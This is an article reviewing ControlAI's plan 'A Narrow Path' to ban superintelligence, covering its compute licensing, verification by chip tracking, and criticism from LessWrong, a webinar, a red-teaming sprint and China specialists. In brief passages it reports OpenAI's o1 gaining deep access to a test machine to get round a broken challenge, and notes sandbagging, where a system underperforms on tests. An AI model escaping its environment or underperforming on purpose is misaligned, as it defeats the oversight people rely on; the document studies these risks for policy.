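# Reception and criticism of ControlAI's A Narrow Path, and the debate over its feasibility

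## What A Narrow Path proposes and how it was received

*A Narrow Path* is a policy plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least twenty years. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the security risks of advanced AI, published it in October 2024. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses humans across a wide range of tasks or, in some definitions, surpasses all humans combined. Several companies say they aim to build it. ControlAI's staff think that building it with present knowledge would risk human extinction, because nobody yet knows how to control a system far more capable than its makers. The plan proposes laws and institutions to stop development short of superintelligence while leaving most other AI unrestricted.

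Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, is the lead author, and explained the plan at length in a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (25 October 2024). The staff said they wrote *A Narrow Path* because they had found no other plan that tried to deal with the whole problem. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, recasts much of the plan as proposals for American law. In it, the group says it had also worked on the EU's draft AI Act and on deepfakes.

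### Three phases

A Narrow Path proposes three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, individual countries would pass laws and set up regulators to prevent superintelligence. Phase 1, Stability, would add international institutions so that those laws do not collapse once a rival state or a rogue group sees an advantage in ignoring them. Phase 2, Flourishing, would use the time gained in the earlier phases to develop the science needed to build powerful AI that people can control.

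Most of Phase 1 borrows from nuclear arms control. Miotti compares compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI system, to uranium. Inspectors can track the hardware because it is physical, large and expensive, and comes from few suppliers. A commission modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor stocks of compute and check that each country was enforcing the safety rules. Arms-control specialists call this kind of checking verification.

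States that joined would also receive research results from a joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), once it had shown the results to be safe. GUARD would do advanced research that private companies could not legally do, under national-security levels of protection. Miotti describes it as an outlet for competitive pressure. A government tempted to break or leave the agreement for its own gain would already have a stake in the joint project.

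Phase 2 is the least worked out. Miotti compares the study of intelligence today to the study of temperature before thermometers, when people could feel differences in temperature but not measure them. With a proper science of measuring intelligence, a developer could state before training what a system would be able to do. The AI from this phase would look more like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, than like an agent acting on its own in the world.

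### What Phase 0 would forbid

Nearly all the criticism of the plan concerns Phase 0, which rests on four conditions.

A Narrow Path would ban AIs from improving other AIs. Miotti argues that a limit on any one system means little if that system can produce a stronger successor at machine speed. To keep ordinary software out of the ban, ControlAI coined the term "found system" for AI that is produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by hand, which includes today's language models. The ban covers found systems that work on other found systems. Miotti clearly wants to stop GPT-4 from helping considerably to make GPT-5, for example. A developer could still use AI to transcribe a meeting about GPT-5, and courts would decide the cases in between.

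A Narrow Path would prohibit AIs that can break out of their virtual or physical environment, because a system that escapes also evades every other safeguard. Miotti's example is OpenAI's o1 model. In a 2024 security test, o1 was given a challenge that was broken, gained deep access to the machine running the test, and solved the challenge in a new environment it started there. ControlAI's later wording covers more than breakouts. The 2025 submission and a ControlAI brief not tied to any one country would let a regulator forbid access to outside systems even where someone has authorised it.

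The third thing the plan prohibits is unbounded AIs, which are systems whose capabilities the developer cannot state in advance. The requirement is modeled on bridge engineering, where engineers calculate how many cars a bridge will bear before anyone drives over it. A program trained only on cancer images easily meets this requirement. A general-purpose system could also meet it if its developer can show that it lacks the specific dangerous capability at issue, for instance because its training data contained nothing about chemistry. Miotti thinks this is possible in principle but says nobody has done it yet.

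The remaining condition limits the general intelligence of AI systems, and ControlAI would enforce it through licences. Its 2025 submission puts numbers on them, in FLOP, a count of single arithmetic operations:

- a training licence for any developer whose model takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train;
- a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that run above 10^17 FLOP per second, with duties to track hardware and to know their customers;
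- an application licence for anyone who builds a product on a licensed model, with automatic approval for products substantially like ones already licensed.

The 10^25 figure is a threshold for training compute, above which a developer needs permission or may not proceed at all. ControlAI would also cap the total computing power of any single data centre. The cap would lengthen breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to train a forbidden system using permitted equipment. A data centre running continuously at 10^17 FLOP per second would need 100 million seconds, or a little over three years, to perform 10^25 operations. This calculation assumes that the violator uses only one site and that 10^25 operations still produce a system about as capable as they did when the regulator chose the threshold.

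Miotti grants that the second assumption is weak. Algorithmic progress makes any fixed threshold less reliable because better methods reach the same capability with less compute. The growing use of inference compute, the computing power used when a model runs, for example on longer reasoning, has the same effect. As a fallback, ControlAI proposes that regulators treat any AI that outperforms human remote workers at their own tasks as though it had crossed the compute threshold, however little compute went into it. No test for this existed in 2024, and Miotti wanted governments to start building one.

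A Narrow Path would let the regulators halt a training run, permanently revoke a licence and have individuals prosecuted. In the extreme case, they could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

### The twenty years, and what stays legal

ControlAI claims that the Phase 0 measures in A Narrow Path, if executed correctly, should keep anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. That number is a design target, and Miotti calls it a "forcing function". Writing it down made the authors ask whether they would actually predict that the whole package would hold for twenty years, which Miotti compares to working through a mathematical proof. A vaguer aim would have let them collect measures that merely seem to help.

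The choice of twenty years is less precise. ControlAI estimated in 2024 that superintelligence might arrive within three to fifteen years, so the measures have to last beyond the end of that range. Governments also move slowly, and it takes time to build new international institutions and develop a new science. Miotti acknowledges that the work might finish sooner, but reports that people who know how long it takes to build institutions tend to think twenty years is too short.

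A Narrow Path would keep much of AI legal throughout. People could still improve AI systems themselves and use handwritten code to optimise other handwritten code, and chip designers could still use AI. Narrow scientific and medical systems would pass the boundedness test fairly easily. Miotti expects most labour to be automated at current rates even without superintelligence, and schools and workplaces to look completely different within five to ten years. It is harder to say how much room is left for general-purpose chatbots and agents, since they are found systems and few developers could state the systems' limits in advance.

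### Reception

ControlAI posted the executive summary on LessWrong, a forum whose members have debated AI risk for many years. The readers who commented were mostly sympathetic and focused on details. One thought the summary was essentially right but wanted a final phase for augmenting human intelligence. Another suggestion was that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions to reduce industry opposition. A reader worried that companies would hesitate to use an expensive kill switch on their own models, but added that the plan probably addressed this through controls built into the chips. Two objections were more fundamental. One was that monitoring large data centres does not stop algorithmic progress. The other was that the ban on AIs improving AIs is either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter.

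In the longest comment, a reader asked whether each of four factual claims in the plan's introduction was supported by reasoning or a reliable source.

| Claim in the introduction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recent history shows that people can create AI to rival humanity | Failed | The footnote leads to a magazine article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test in March 2023 |
| Companies are investing to build superintelligence and say it is a matter of "when", not "if" | Passed | Two sources, one by an Anthropic employee and one announcing research grants, expect such systems |
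| Superintelligence could cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars | Failed | No source, and no indication of whose "reasonable estimates" these are |
| World leaders, scientists and industry leaders have acknowledged the extinction risk | Passed | Public statements mostly bear it out |

The commenter concluded overall that the piece was written more to move its readers than to describe the world, and that about half the introduction's claims were accurate descriptions. But the commenter agreed or sympathised with many of the claims, thought the first failed claim was probably true and the other might be, and rated the plan about equal to other AI policy advocacy. The commenter did not check the plan's three phases.

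Some replies defended ControlAI, arguing that a writer can omit a reference and still be trying to describe the world. Others argued that the "when, not if" claim should also have failed, because the Anthropic employee had written in a personal capacity and both sources contain hedges such as "possibility" and "could arrive". That correction seems right, and it leaves one of the four claims intact. This is a fair criticism of the introduction's scholarship, but it has little bearing on whether a licensing regime would work.

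Someone posted a link to A Narrow Path on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked what others thought of its proposals. The post seems to have drawn no comments.

A more formal discussion followed on 9 November 2024, when the futurist David Wood chaired a webinar on the plan and on *The Compendium*, a longer statement of the case that AI threatens extinction. Miotti sat on the panel with Chris Scammell of the AI company Conjecture, Robert Whitfield of the One World Trust, Mariana Todorova of the Millennium Project and Daniel Faggella of the research firm Emerj. The panel talked for so long that most of the audience's questions went unanswered. Wood (2024) published eighteen of them with draft replies in *The Narrow Path – questions and answers*, on the blog dw2.

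Only two of the eighteen name the plan, and they are among the sharpest. One questioner asked whether the phases should run in parallel, since one or two states or individuals might already hold lasting power over everyone else by the time Phase 0 is finished. Whitfield answered that work on Phase 1 can begin early, but that the pause has to be secured first. The other questioner raised the veto that major states would hold on Phase 1's executive board, recalling that a veto had blocked the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Whitfield suggested a quick first treaty that keeps the vetoes and a stronger one later, which addresses speed but does not explain why a state would later give up its veto.

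A few days later, Wood called the Phase 0 list "as good a starting point as any" in an essay that sorts policies on superintelligence into four choices.

In June 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, an organisation that runs short research competitions on AI safety, hosted a sprint in which participants looked for ways the plan would fail. Gideon Daniel Giftson T's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (2025) examined all six Phase 0 policies. It reports vague definitions, which the project set out to correct, and technically unsound rules on AI capabilities. It also argues that states have too little incentive to sign, that the licensing framework is inequitable, and that the plan does not prepare for rare, extreme events. It goes further than ControlAI by proposing oversight that begins at chip manufacture and a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. It concludes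 that even these measures would not guarantee twenty years without superintelligence.

The sprint's reviewer called this a "thoughtful analysis" and singled out its points about sandbagging and the shortage of incentives to join the treaty as formulated in Phase 0. A system that sandbags performs below its real ability on a test, which would be a problem for any rule that depends on comparing AIs with remote workers. A project written for a short competition is weak evidence of how a treaty would work, but another participant reached a similar conclusion about incentives by asking how the plan would fare inside China's political system. Two ControlAI staff members gave feedback on that draft.

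### Who disputes what

Very little of the published criticism addresses *A Narrow Path* by name. Most of the criticism that does is in the LessWrong thread, the two webinar questions and the work from the sprint, and nearly all of it comes from people who want to prevent or at least delay superintelligence. The more serious objections come from writers arguing about AI treaties or superintelligence in general, and apply to this plan by extension.

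Safety researchers who share the aim disagree about how to delay superintelligence and for how long. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for a grim 2025 forecast, wants superintelligence delayed until 2040 and believes people can slow it but not prevent it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with FLOP thresholds and chip tracking, that would last until development can proceed safely, with no fixed end date. ControlAI also disagrees with potential allies. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, it opposes a domestic ban on new data centres, arguing that this would constrain one link in the supply chain and leave Chinese firms such as Alibaba free to build superintelligence.

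People who study China mostly don't dispute the goal, but ask who inside the Chinese state would enforce it. National-security writers may reject the goal itself. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that the United States and China are investing so heavily in AI because it can make a state more powerful.

Accelerationists hold that AI development should go faster, and oppose restraints on it. A questioner at the webinar cited Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as believing that faster AI development is the most effective way to deal with climate change, and warned that this view is widespread and needs an answer. Wood did not answer that question, but in reply to a similar one he said that narrow AI could deal with climate change.

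Others doubt the premise that superintelligence is possible, or near. A member of the same audience asked whether self-improving AI might reach a limit because it has only human knowledge to learn from. Scammell pointed to chess, where programs surpassed human players long ago, and said that nobody should rely on such a limit for safety.

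## Whether the technical limits could be enforced

If no natural barrier keeps AI from reaching superintelligence, governments have to set a limit and catch anyone who exceeds it. ControlAI thinks they could, mainly because advanced AI still depends on hardware that is scarce and hard to hide.

### ControlAI's case

The argument for enforceability starts with the chip supply chain. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) writes that TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Only ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines needed to make them, and NVIDIA in the United States designs most of the leading chips. Inspectors at a handful of companies could therefore record where new chips go. Frontier developers need those chips. The computing power required for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade,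 according to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a UN advisory brief.

The chips end up in data centres that use as much power as a small city and are visible to satellites. Miotti gives the example of a site in the United Arab Emirates, whose construction the Federation of American Scientists mapped from 2024 to 2025 with freely available images. Nobody was trying to hide that site, though, and a concealed one would be harder to find.

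*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) had already proposed a worldwide cap on the compute used to train any one system. A Narrow Path adds a cap on each data centre, to lengthen the breakout time. Suppose, for illustration, that the law forbids training runs of 10^27 FLOP and caps each site at 10^19 FLOP per second, which is about ten thousand NVIDIA H100 chips running at full speed. The forbidden run would take 10^27 ÷ 10^19 = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years, and inspectors would have that long to notice it.

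Inspectors would visit in person at first, and later the chips could automate some of the checks. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute podcast that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and others were working on chips that could confirm that a developer still holds a valid licence and measure how much compute a training run uses. Miotti expects such chips to give inspectors far more visibility than they have into nuclear programmes, but does not want governments to wait for them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, gives this some support. It finds that even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative technology, some of them with existing hardware.

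Enforcement requires stopping forbidden training runs as well as detecting them. A Narrow Path would have cloud providers build in a way to shut down training on their machines. One LessWrong reader expected companies to hesitate to use the switch because a shutdown would be so expensive. The reader wanted the regulator to control it instead, and companies to be able to sue for damages after a needless shutdown. This would remove the companies' conflict of interest, but an agency that has to pay for every false alarm will hesitate too, so the right to sue would need limits.

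### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress shortens the breakout time even if nobody smuggles chips. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on extinction risk from AI, discuss this problem at length in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They rely on a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a rate at which the illustrative data centre would not stay safe for long.

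| Years of threefold progress | FLOP needed for the same result | Time at the capped site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 13 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 4 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 6 weeks |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 5 days |

To keep the breakout time at 3.2 years, the regulator would also have to cut the cap threefold every year. After ten years the cap would be about 59,000 times lower, below the computing power of a single H100. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Scher and colleagues worry that the next such jump could come with little warning.

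Nathan Helm-Burger, who has developed tests of whether AI could help people make biological weapons, put this objection to ControlAI in the LessWrong thread. In Helm-Burger's view, A Narrow Path fails if groups with little compute can make large algorithmic advances, or if people with modest help from AI have a considerable chance of making them.

Helm-Burger also thinks that halting large training runs would backfire. *A path to human autonomy*, Helm-Burger's own plan for the transition to advanced AI, calls these runs "a symptom of progress in AI, not the key driving factor". Laboratories that could no longer build bigger models would use their engineers and chips to search for better methods, and the first large run after the halt might produce a model thousands or millions of times more capable. To prevent that, governments would have to move the researchers and the compute out of research.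 A worldwide ban on AI research would be harder still, because research doesn't need large blocks of compute. The ban would have to cover every unmonitored personal computer, which Helm-Burger considers infeasible.

The "thousands" figure in this argument is close to the historical record, since Helm-Burger estimates that improvements to the transformer have totaled roughly a thousandfold over seven years, or about 2.7-fold a year. The "millions" figure depends on AI speeding up the research, and Helm-Burger presents it as a bad case worth preparing for.

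One reply is that research needs compute too, because laboratories test new methods by training models with them. Plan A, a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China put AI under joint control, relies heavily on this point. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the project's forecasters consider a secret Chinese programme running on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed. They calculate that it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage.

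That figure comes from a model, and nobody has observed how fast algorithms improve when compute is scarce. The threefold rate comes from a period when developers were rapidly increasing their training compute, so it probably overstates what a small, isolated group could do. This only partly helps A Narrow Path, because the plan still allows people to improve AI systems and licensed companies to run large data centres, so the progress that weakens its thresholds could happen openly.

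Scher and colleagues would close that gap by restricting the research itself. They think this is normally a bad idea but necessary here, since a limit on compute alone lets capabilities grow through better algorithms. To address the personal-computer problem, they would watch the researchers instead. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. This proposal is more complete than ControlAI's, but it would restrict scientific freedom much more, and it would be less effective if AI systems could do those researchers' work.

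ControlAI's backstop, a test comparing AI systems with remote workers, would stop a licensed company's product from evading the rules through an algorithmic breakthrough. But a hidden group would not submit its system for the test. The test also comes late, because a regulator can run it only after somebody has built the system.

In the 2026 essay, Miotti concedes much of the underlying point. He expects better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips over the coming decade, and allows that "within a few years" superintelligence might take so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible. Terrorists and other small groups might eventually be able to build it. Miotti uses this forecast as a reason to act at once, but it is also hard to reconcile with measures meant to hold for twenty years, unless they slow algorithms and hardware as well as training runs.

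### Inference compute and distributed training

A developer can also get more from a permitted model by using more compute when it runs. Miotti said on the podcast that this "challenges" limits on training compute without invalidating them. ControlAI had expected the technology to change, so Phase 0 does not rely on compute alone. The site cap also helps because it limits a data centre's total computing power however the chips are used.

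Scher and colleagues are more worried. They regard OpenAI's o-series, the reasoning models that began with o1, as an early sign that large training runs may matter less in future. Once a model capable of catastrophic harm has been trained, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which takes much more invasive measures. Their proposed agreement would stop training early to avoid this. They warn that it would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon but could become inadequate if they wait. A Narrow Path faces the same problem with a looser threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is four times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training but well below the 10^25 FLOP at which ControlAI would begin to require a training licence.

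Distributed training, which splits one run across many sites, threatens a per-site cap more directly. If ten of the illustrative data centres could share the 10^27 FLOP run without losing speed, they would finish it in under four months. Miotti replied that they would lose a great deal of speed, because training depends on how quickly information moves between neighbouring chips, and that a project spread over several countries would face the authorities in each. He argued that inspections and sanctions would deal with any remaining attempts, even without on-chip checks.

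Miotti's point about speed is strongest for volunteers who pool home computers over the internet, and weaker for a company or state with several large data centres and fast connections between them. To cover that case, a regulator would need to count all the chips one owner controls, as well as those in each building.

### The ban on AIs improving AIs

If people can make a compute threshold less effective in a few years, AI systems that do research might do it in months. The ban on AIs improving AIs is therefore the part of A Narrow Path most relevant to Helm-Burger's worst case, and it drew the sharpest exchange in the comments on ControlAI's LessWrong post.

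The commenter who called the ban too unpopular or too weak also thought it added little protection beyond the other three conditions, and preferred a less burdensome plan that kept those three and reacted more to events. ControlAI replied that its definition of "found systems" would confine the ban to a very small subset of AI activities. The commenter countered that nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, fits the definition, so the ban would still be fairly onerous.

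The rejoinder is right about the definition, but the ban applies only when one found system works on another, so a hospital or a law firm could go on using ChatGPT. The burden would fall mainly on AI developers, and its size would depend on how much AI help the ban allowed. Miotti said on the podcast that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already used their models to help engineers build the next ones faster. Miotti called this a spectrum and wanted companies to adopt protocols against full self-improvement.

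Two years later, such help is normal practice. When Helm-Burger wrote, estimates of the speed-up from coding assistants ranged from 5 to 20%, and Helm-Burger feared a feedback loop if it passed 100%. By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. The ban would now stop a great deal, which greatly weakens the criticism that it addresses too little. But companies would also have to give up tools they use every day, so the criticism that it is too unpopular is somewhat stronger. A court applying Miotti's test, whether one model "considerably" helped to build the next, would probably find against all of the leading laboratories.

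The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a milder alternative called "pacing". Government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff into spreading existing AI more widely, or into research that makes further automation safer. Regulators would not have to decide whether a particular piece of assistance breaks the law. But because automation could continue up to the threshold, they would have to recognise the dangerous level before anyone reached it. Miotti doubts that anyone can do that yet, which is why ControlAI proposes a ban.

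### Finding the chips

Newer verification proposals focus less on the size of each data centre and more on tracking where every chip is. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at half their top speed would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so this hardware limit gives roughly the same breakout time as the illustrative cap, at a far smaller scale.

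Scher and colleagues insist on tracking down existing chips as well as new ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Neither Washington nor Beijing would believe that the other had declared all its chips, so inspectors would need physical access, at least at first. The agreement would still leave a lot of hardware in place. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and their supply chain would lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more, but say they chose the weaker version so that existing AI could still be used.

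Plan A relies on the same kind of tracking. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that each side could audit. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, because most sit in enormous data centres and the rest appear in the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. If the estimate is right, each government could be confident that at least that share of the other's chips was under audit. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team still has "substantial uncertainty" about them, which a figure as precise as 98.5% does not convey.

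Chip smuggling is a reason to doubt the customer records in particular. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) recounts that since 2022 the United States has required export licences for the highest-performance chips and has refused them by default for China. The US House Select Committee on China still finds gaps in both the policy and its enforcement. CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, wanted sellers to investigate their customers more thoroughly and the Commerce Department to require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or changes owner. The proposed notice rule suggests that existing records do not reliably show where chips end up.

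CNAS also recommended software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China, which would help with honest owners. Scher and colleagues consider such remote checks immature and expect that uncooperative owners could get around them, so they want inspectors to find the chips first.

Smuggling under export controls is an imperfect guide to cheating under a treaty. The United States is now trying to keep chips out of China, whose government wants them. Under a treaty, both governments would have agreed to inspections, though how much difference that would make depends on enforcement inside China. The most visible sites would be the easiest to count, even if smaller shipments went undetected.

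The share of chips that inspectors miss matters more for A Narrow Path than for Plan A. The Plan A scenario gives a hidden project the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. If those chips worked together at half their top speed, they could perform 10^25 operations, ControlAI's threshold for a training licence, in about 11 hours, and the illustrative 10^27 in about 46 days. Plan A can tolerate this because legal AI keeps advancing under supervision, and the hidden project would have to overtake it. Under a plan that holds everyone below a fixed limit, inspectors would have to find the hidden chips within weeks, or the limit would have to be far enough below superintelligence that a project of that size still could not reach it.

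## Whether rival states and unregulated actors would build it anyway

The most familiar objection to banning superintelligence is that rival states and unregulated actors would build it anyway. Inspectors can count chips only in countries that let them in, so even perfect verification among a treaty's members could not establish what everyone else would do.

### The objection

Helm-Burger's plan, *A path to human autonomy*, quotes an old warning by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge thought advances in automation give such a large economic and military advantage that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

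If the United States adopted Phase 0 alone, its laboratories would stop at the limit and Chinese laboratories would not. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are Chinese. In late 2026 they trail the strongest public American systems by only some months, so China could quickly take the lead. A joint American and Chinese ban would move the problem to countries outside it. Some of them have the money and electricity for large data centres and would welcome researchers who lost their jobs because of the ban. Reluctance to join could also spread, because companies in undecided countries would warn their governments about competing with unrestricted firms. If better algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed, covert groups could eventually try to build superintelligence too. Developers who obey the law are probably also more careful, so a ban with gaps might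 leave superintelligence to the people least likely to build it safely.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument in November, saying that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

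ControlAI accepts part of the objection, which is why it opposes a purely domestic ban on new data centres and why *A Narrow Path* includes a Phase 1. But Phase 0 comes first, so a country that passed the Phase 0 laws early would restrict its own developers before anything bound its rivals. With a lead of some months, it could not wait long for Phase 1.

### ControlAI's answer

Miotti argues that no state would win by building superintelligence first, because the system would pursue its own objectives and the state would lose control of it along with everyone else. Miotti calls this "the ultimate principal-agent problem", after the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your aims and not their own. On this argument, a government that understood the danger would hold back even if its rival had not promised to do the same.

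The argument that superintelligence can't be controlled will only deter leaders who believe it. A government confident that its scientists can control the system still has a reason to build it. A government that doesn't want superintelligence may also cheat, because it wants a system just above the permitted limit for cyber operations or weapons design and trusts itself to stop in time. Miotti thinks nobody can yet say at what point systems become dangerous, which is a good reason for caution but also makes it easy to excuse going slightly past the limit.

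On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Miotti also argued that the alternative to cooperation is war. In Miotti's view, if states cannot agree to prevent superintelligence, one of them will eventually have to force the others to stop, and "forcing a nuclear power is quite tricky". Miotti sees no way for one country to take over all the others without a conflict. But states can also race for years without fighting, as they do now, or damage each other's projects without going to war. Miotti is right that the lack of a treaty creates a risk of war, though, because a government that believed its rival was months from a decisive advantage would have a reason to strike first.

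Miotti's 2026 essay proposes export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against countries that stay outside an agreement. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes further. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it would not oblige members to enforce the ban against outsiders, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures". If sanctions failed, it would recognise a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. That threat is credible against a small state with one large data centre, but much less so against a nuclear power.

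Open-weight models pose a separate problem, because no treaty can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Miotti argued on the podcast that sufficiently powerful models must not spread this way, because the longer governments wait to act, the more surveillance they will need to regain control. Current open-weight models are not superintelligent, but they give any group outside the ban a better starting point.

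### Nuclear, biological and cloning controls

Miotti's evidence that states can hold back comes from three technologies, and the nuclear case is the best documented. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that people generally credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down. It also lists four failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and built weapons, and North Korea signed, left and built them. Miotti points out that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945, but the treaty took effect only in 1970, and fear of retaliation must explain much of the restraint. The treaty also let five states keep their weapons, while ControlAI wants the leaders in AI to give up the race as well. Four failures in half a century is a respectable record for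 nuclear weapons, but if ControlAI is right about the danger, a single failure would defeat a ban on superintelligence.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is closer to what ControlAI wants, because it forbids a whole class of weapons to everyone. Miotti acknowledged some defections but stressed how rarely anyone has used such weapons. One defector was the Soviet Union, a founding party, which ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat until Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. The Soviet case partly supports Miotti's insistence on verification, because the convention has no inspectorate, but it also shows that a great power can sign a ban and then break it on a large scale for years.

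Miotti's account of human cloning on the podcast is too strong. It describes a strong and immediate ban, adopted in the United States, China and Russia, on a technology of great economic and military value. The United States has never passed a federal law against cloning a person. It relies on limits on public funding, state laws and the authority its drug regulator claims, and the United Nations declaration of 2005 is not binding. Nobody has shown that a cloned baby exists, so the restraint has held, but few people wanted the product and the medical risks were obvious. In gene editing, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins in 2018 despite broad scientific opposition, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

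In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty proposal, the speaker supports a treaty but uses these examples only to show that governing AI is not a crazy idea, and warns the audience against concluding that "it will be totally fine". The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argue that traditional arms control is poorly suited to human-level AI and propose, among other alternatives, an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. The record supports the speaker's modest claim, but that claim leaves open whether the countries that matter most would comply.

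### Enforcement inside China

Jack Stennett's *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* examines that question in more detail than any other study of ControlAI's plan. The post, which appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, grew out of the June 2025 sprint. Stennett thinks Phase 0 makes four doubtful assumptions about China.

Stennett doubts that the regulators who hold the plan's enforcement powers can be free of political interference in a one-party state. He argues that central government, local officials and favoured companies all put pressure on regulators, who might begin by overlooking an under-reported training run and end up complicit in something much larger. Stennett cites failed attempts to create an independent electricity regulator in the early 2000s, and the planned 2020 stock-market listing of Ant Group, Jack Ma's financial company. The securities regulator blocked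 the listing at the last minute, after Ma had publicly criticised financial regulation and alarmed the central authorities.

The Ant case is ambiguous, since it also shows that Beijing can halt one of its biggest companies almost overnight. Stennett therefore argues that a treaty should require competence, transparency and outside checks rather than independence, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects alongside two Chinese bodies that sit within Party-led ministries. However, China chooses which civilian sites to offer for those inspections, so they do not show that it would open its most sensitive data centres.

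Even a committed central government depends on local officials, whose careers depend on growth, investment and prestige. During the air-pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Local governments might also protect an AI laboratory that has become a regional champion. Stennett suggests using central inspections again, along with international training and equipment that would let outsiders observe local practice without accusing anyone. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes new research on local actors who still inflate their figures to meet growth targets.

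Laboratories might also evade the rules. Stennett thinks the plan borrows too much from Western industries where firms run serious internal compliance systems, and cites Pinduoduo, a retailer whose apps exploited Android flaws to collect user data and interfere with rival apps. Its internal overseers were too weak to prevent this. A laboratory with similar overseers could satisfy auditors who saw only its paperwork. The proposed remedies are technical records that outsiders can check and a role for the Party committees already inside firms. Current Chinese rules provide little of this. According to an interview summarised by ChinAI, they do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and prompt reports to the government.

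The remaining assumption is that the national government will keep wanting to comply. Stennett considers this the biggest obstacle to any ambitious AI treaty.

Stennett also warns against concluding that agreement with China is impossible. The United States and its leading laboratories may be the larger obstacle at present, and telling Beijing in advance that it will cheat could make cheating more likely. With a strong central mandate, Chinese laboratories could even follow safety rules more closely than American ones. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives some support for this optimism. It describes the creation of CnAISDA, a Chinese AI safety body, as a victory for people in China who had long warned of catastrophic risks, though one in tension with the country's domestic focus on development.

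Stennett argues by analogy with finance, pollution and retail, because China has never had to enforce an AI treaty. In each case, rules held once the central government cared about them. Phase 0 therefore depends heavily on what Beijing wants.

### Chips and the incentive to defect

States often keep treaties only while it suits them. Stennett's examples are North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Russia's departure from the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. Whether an AI treaty continues to suit a state depends largely on chips. A country that imports its best chips would lose that supply by defecting, along with trade and reputation, while one that makes its own would lose much less.

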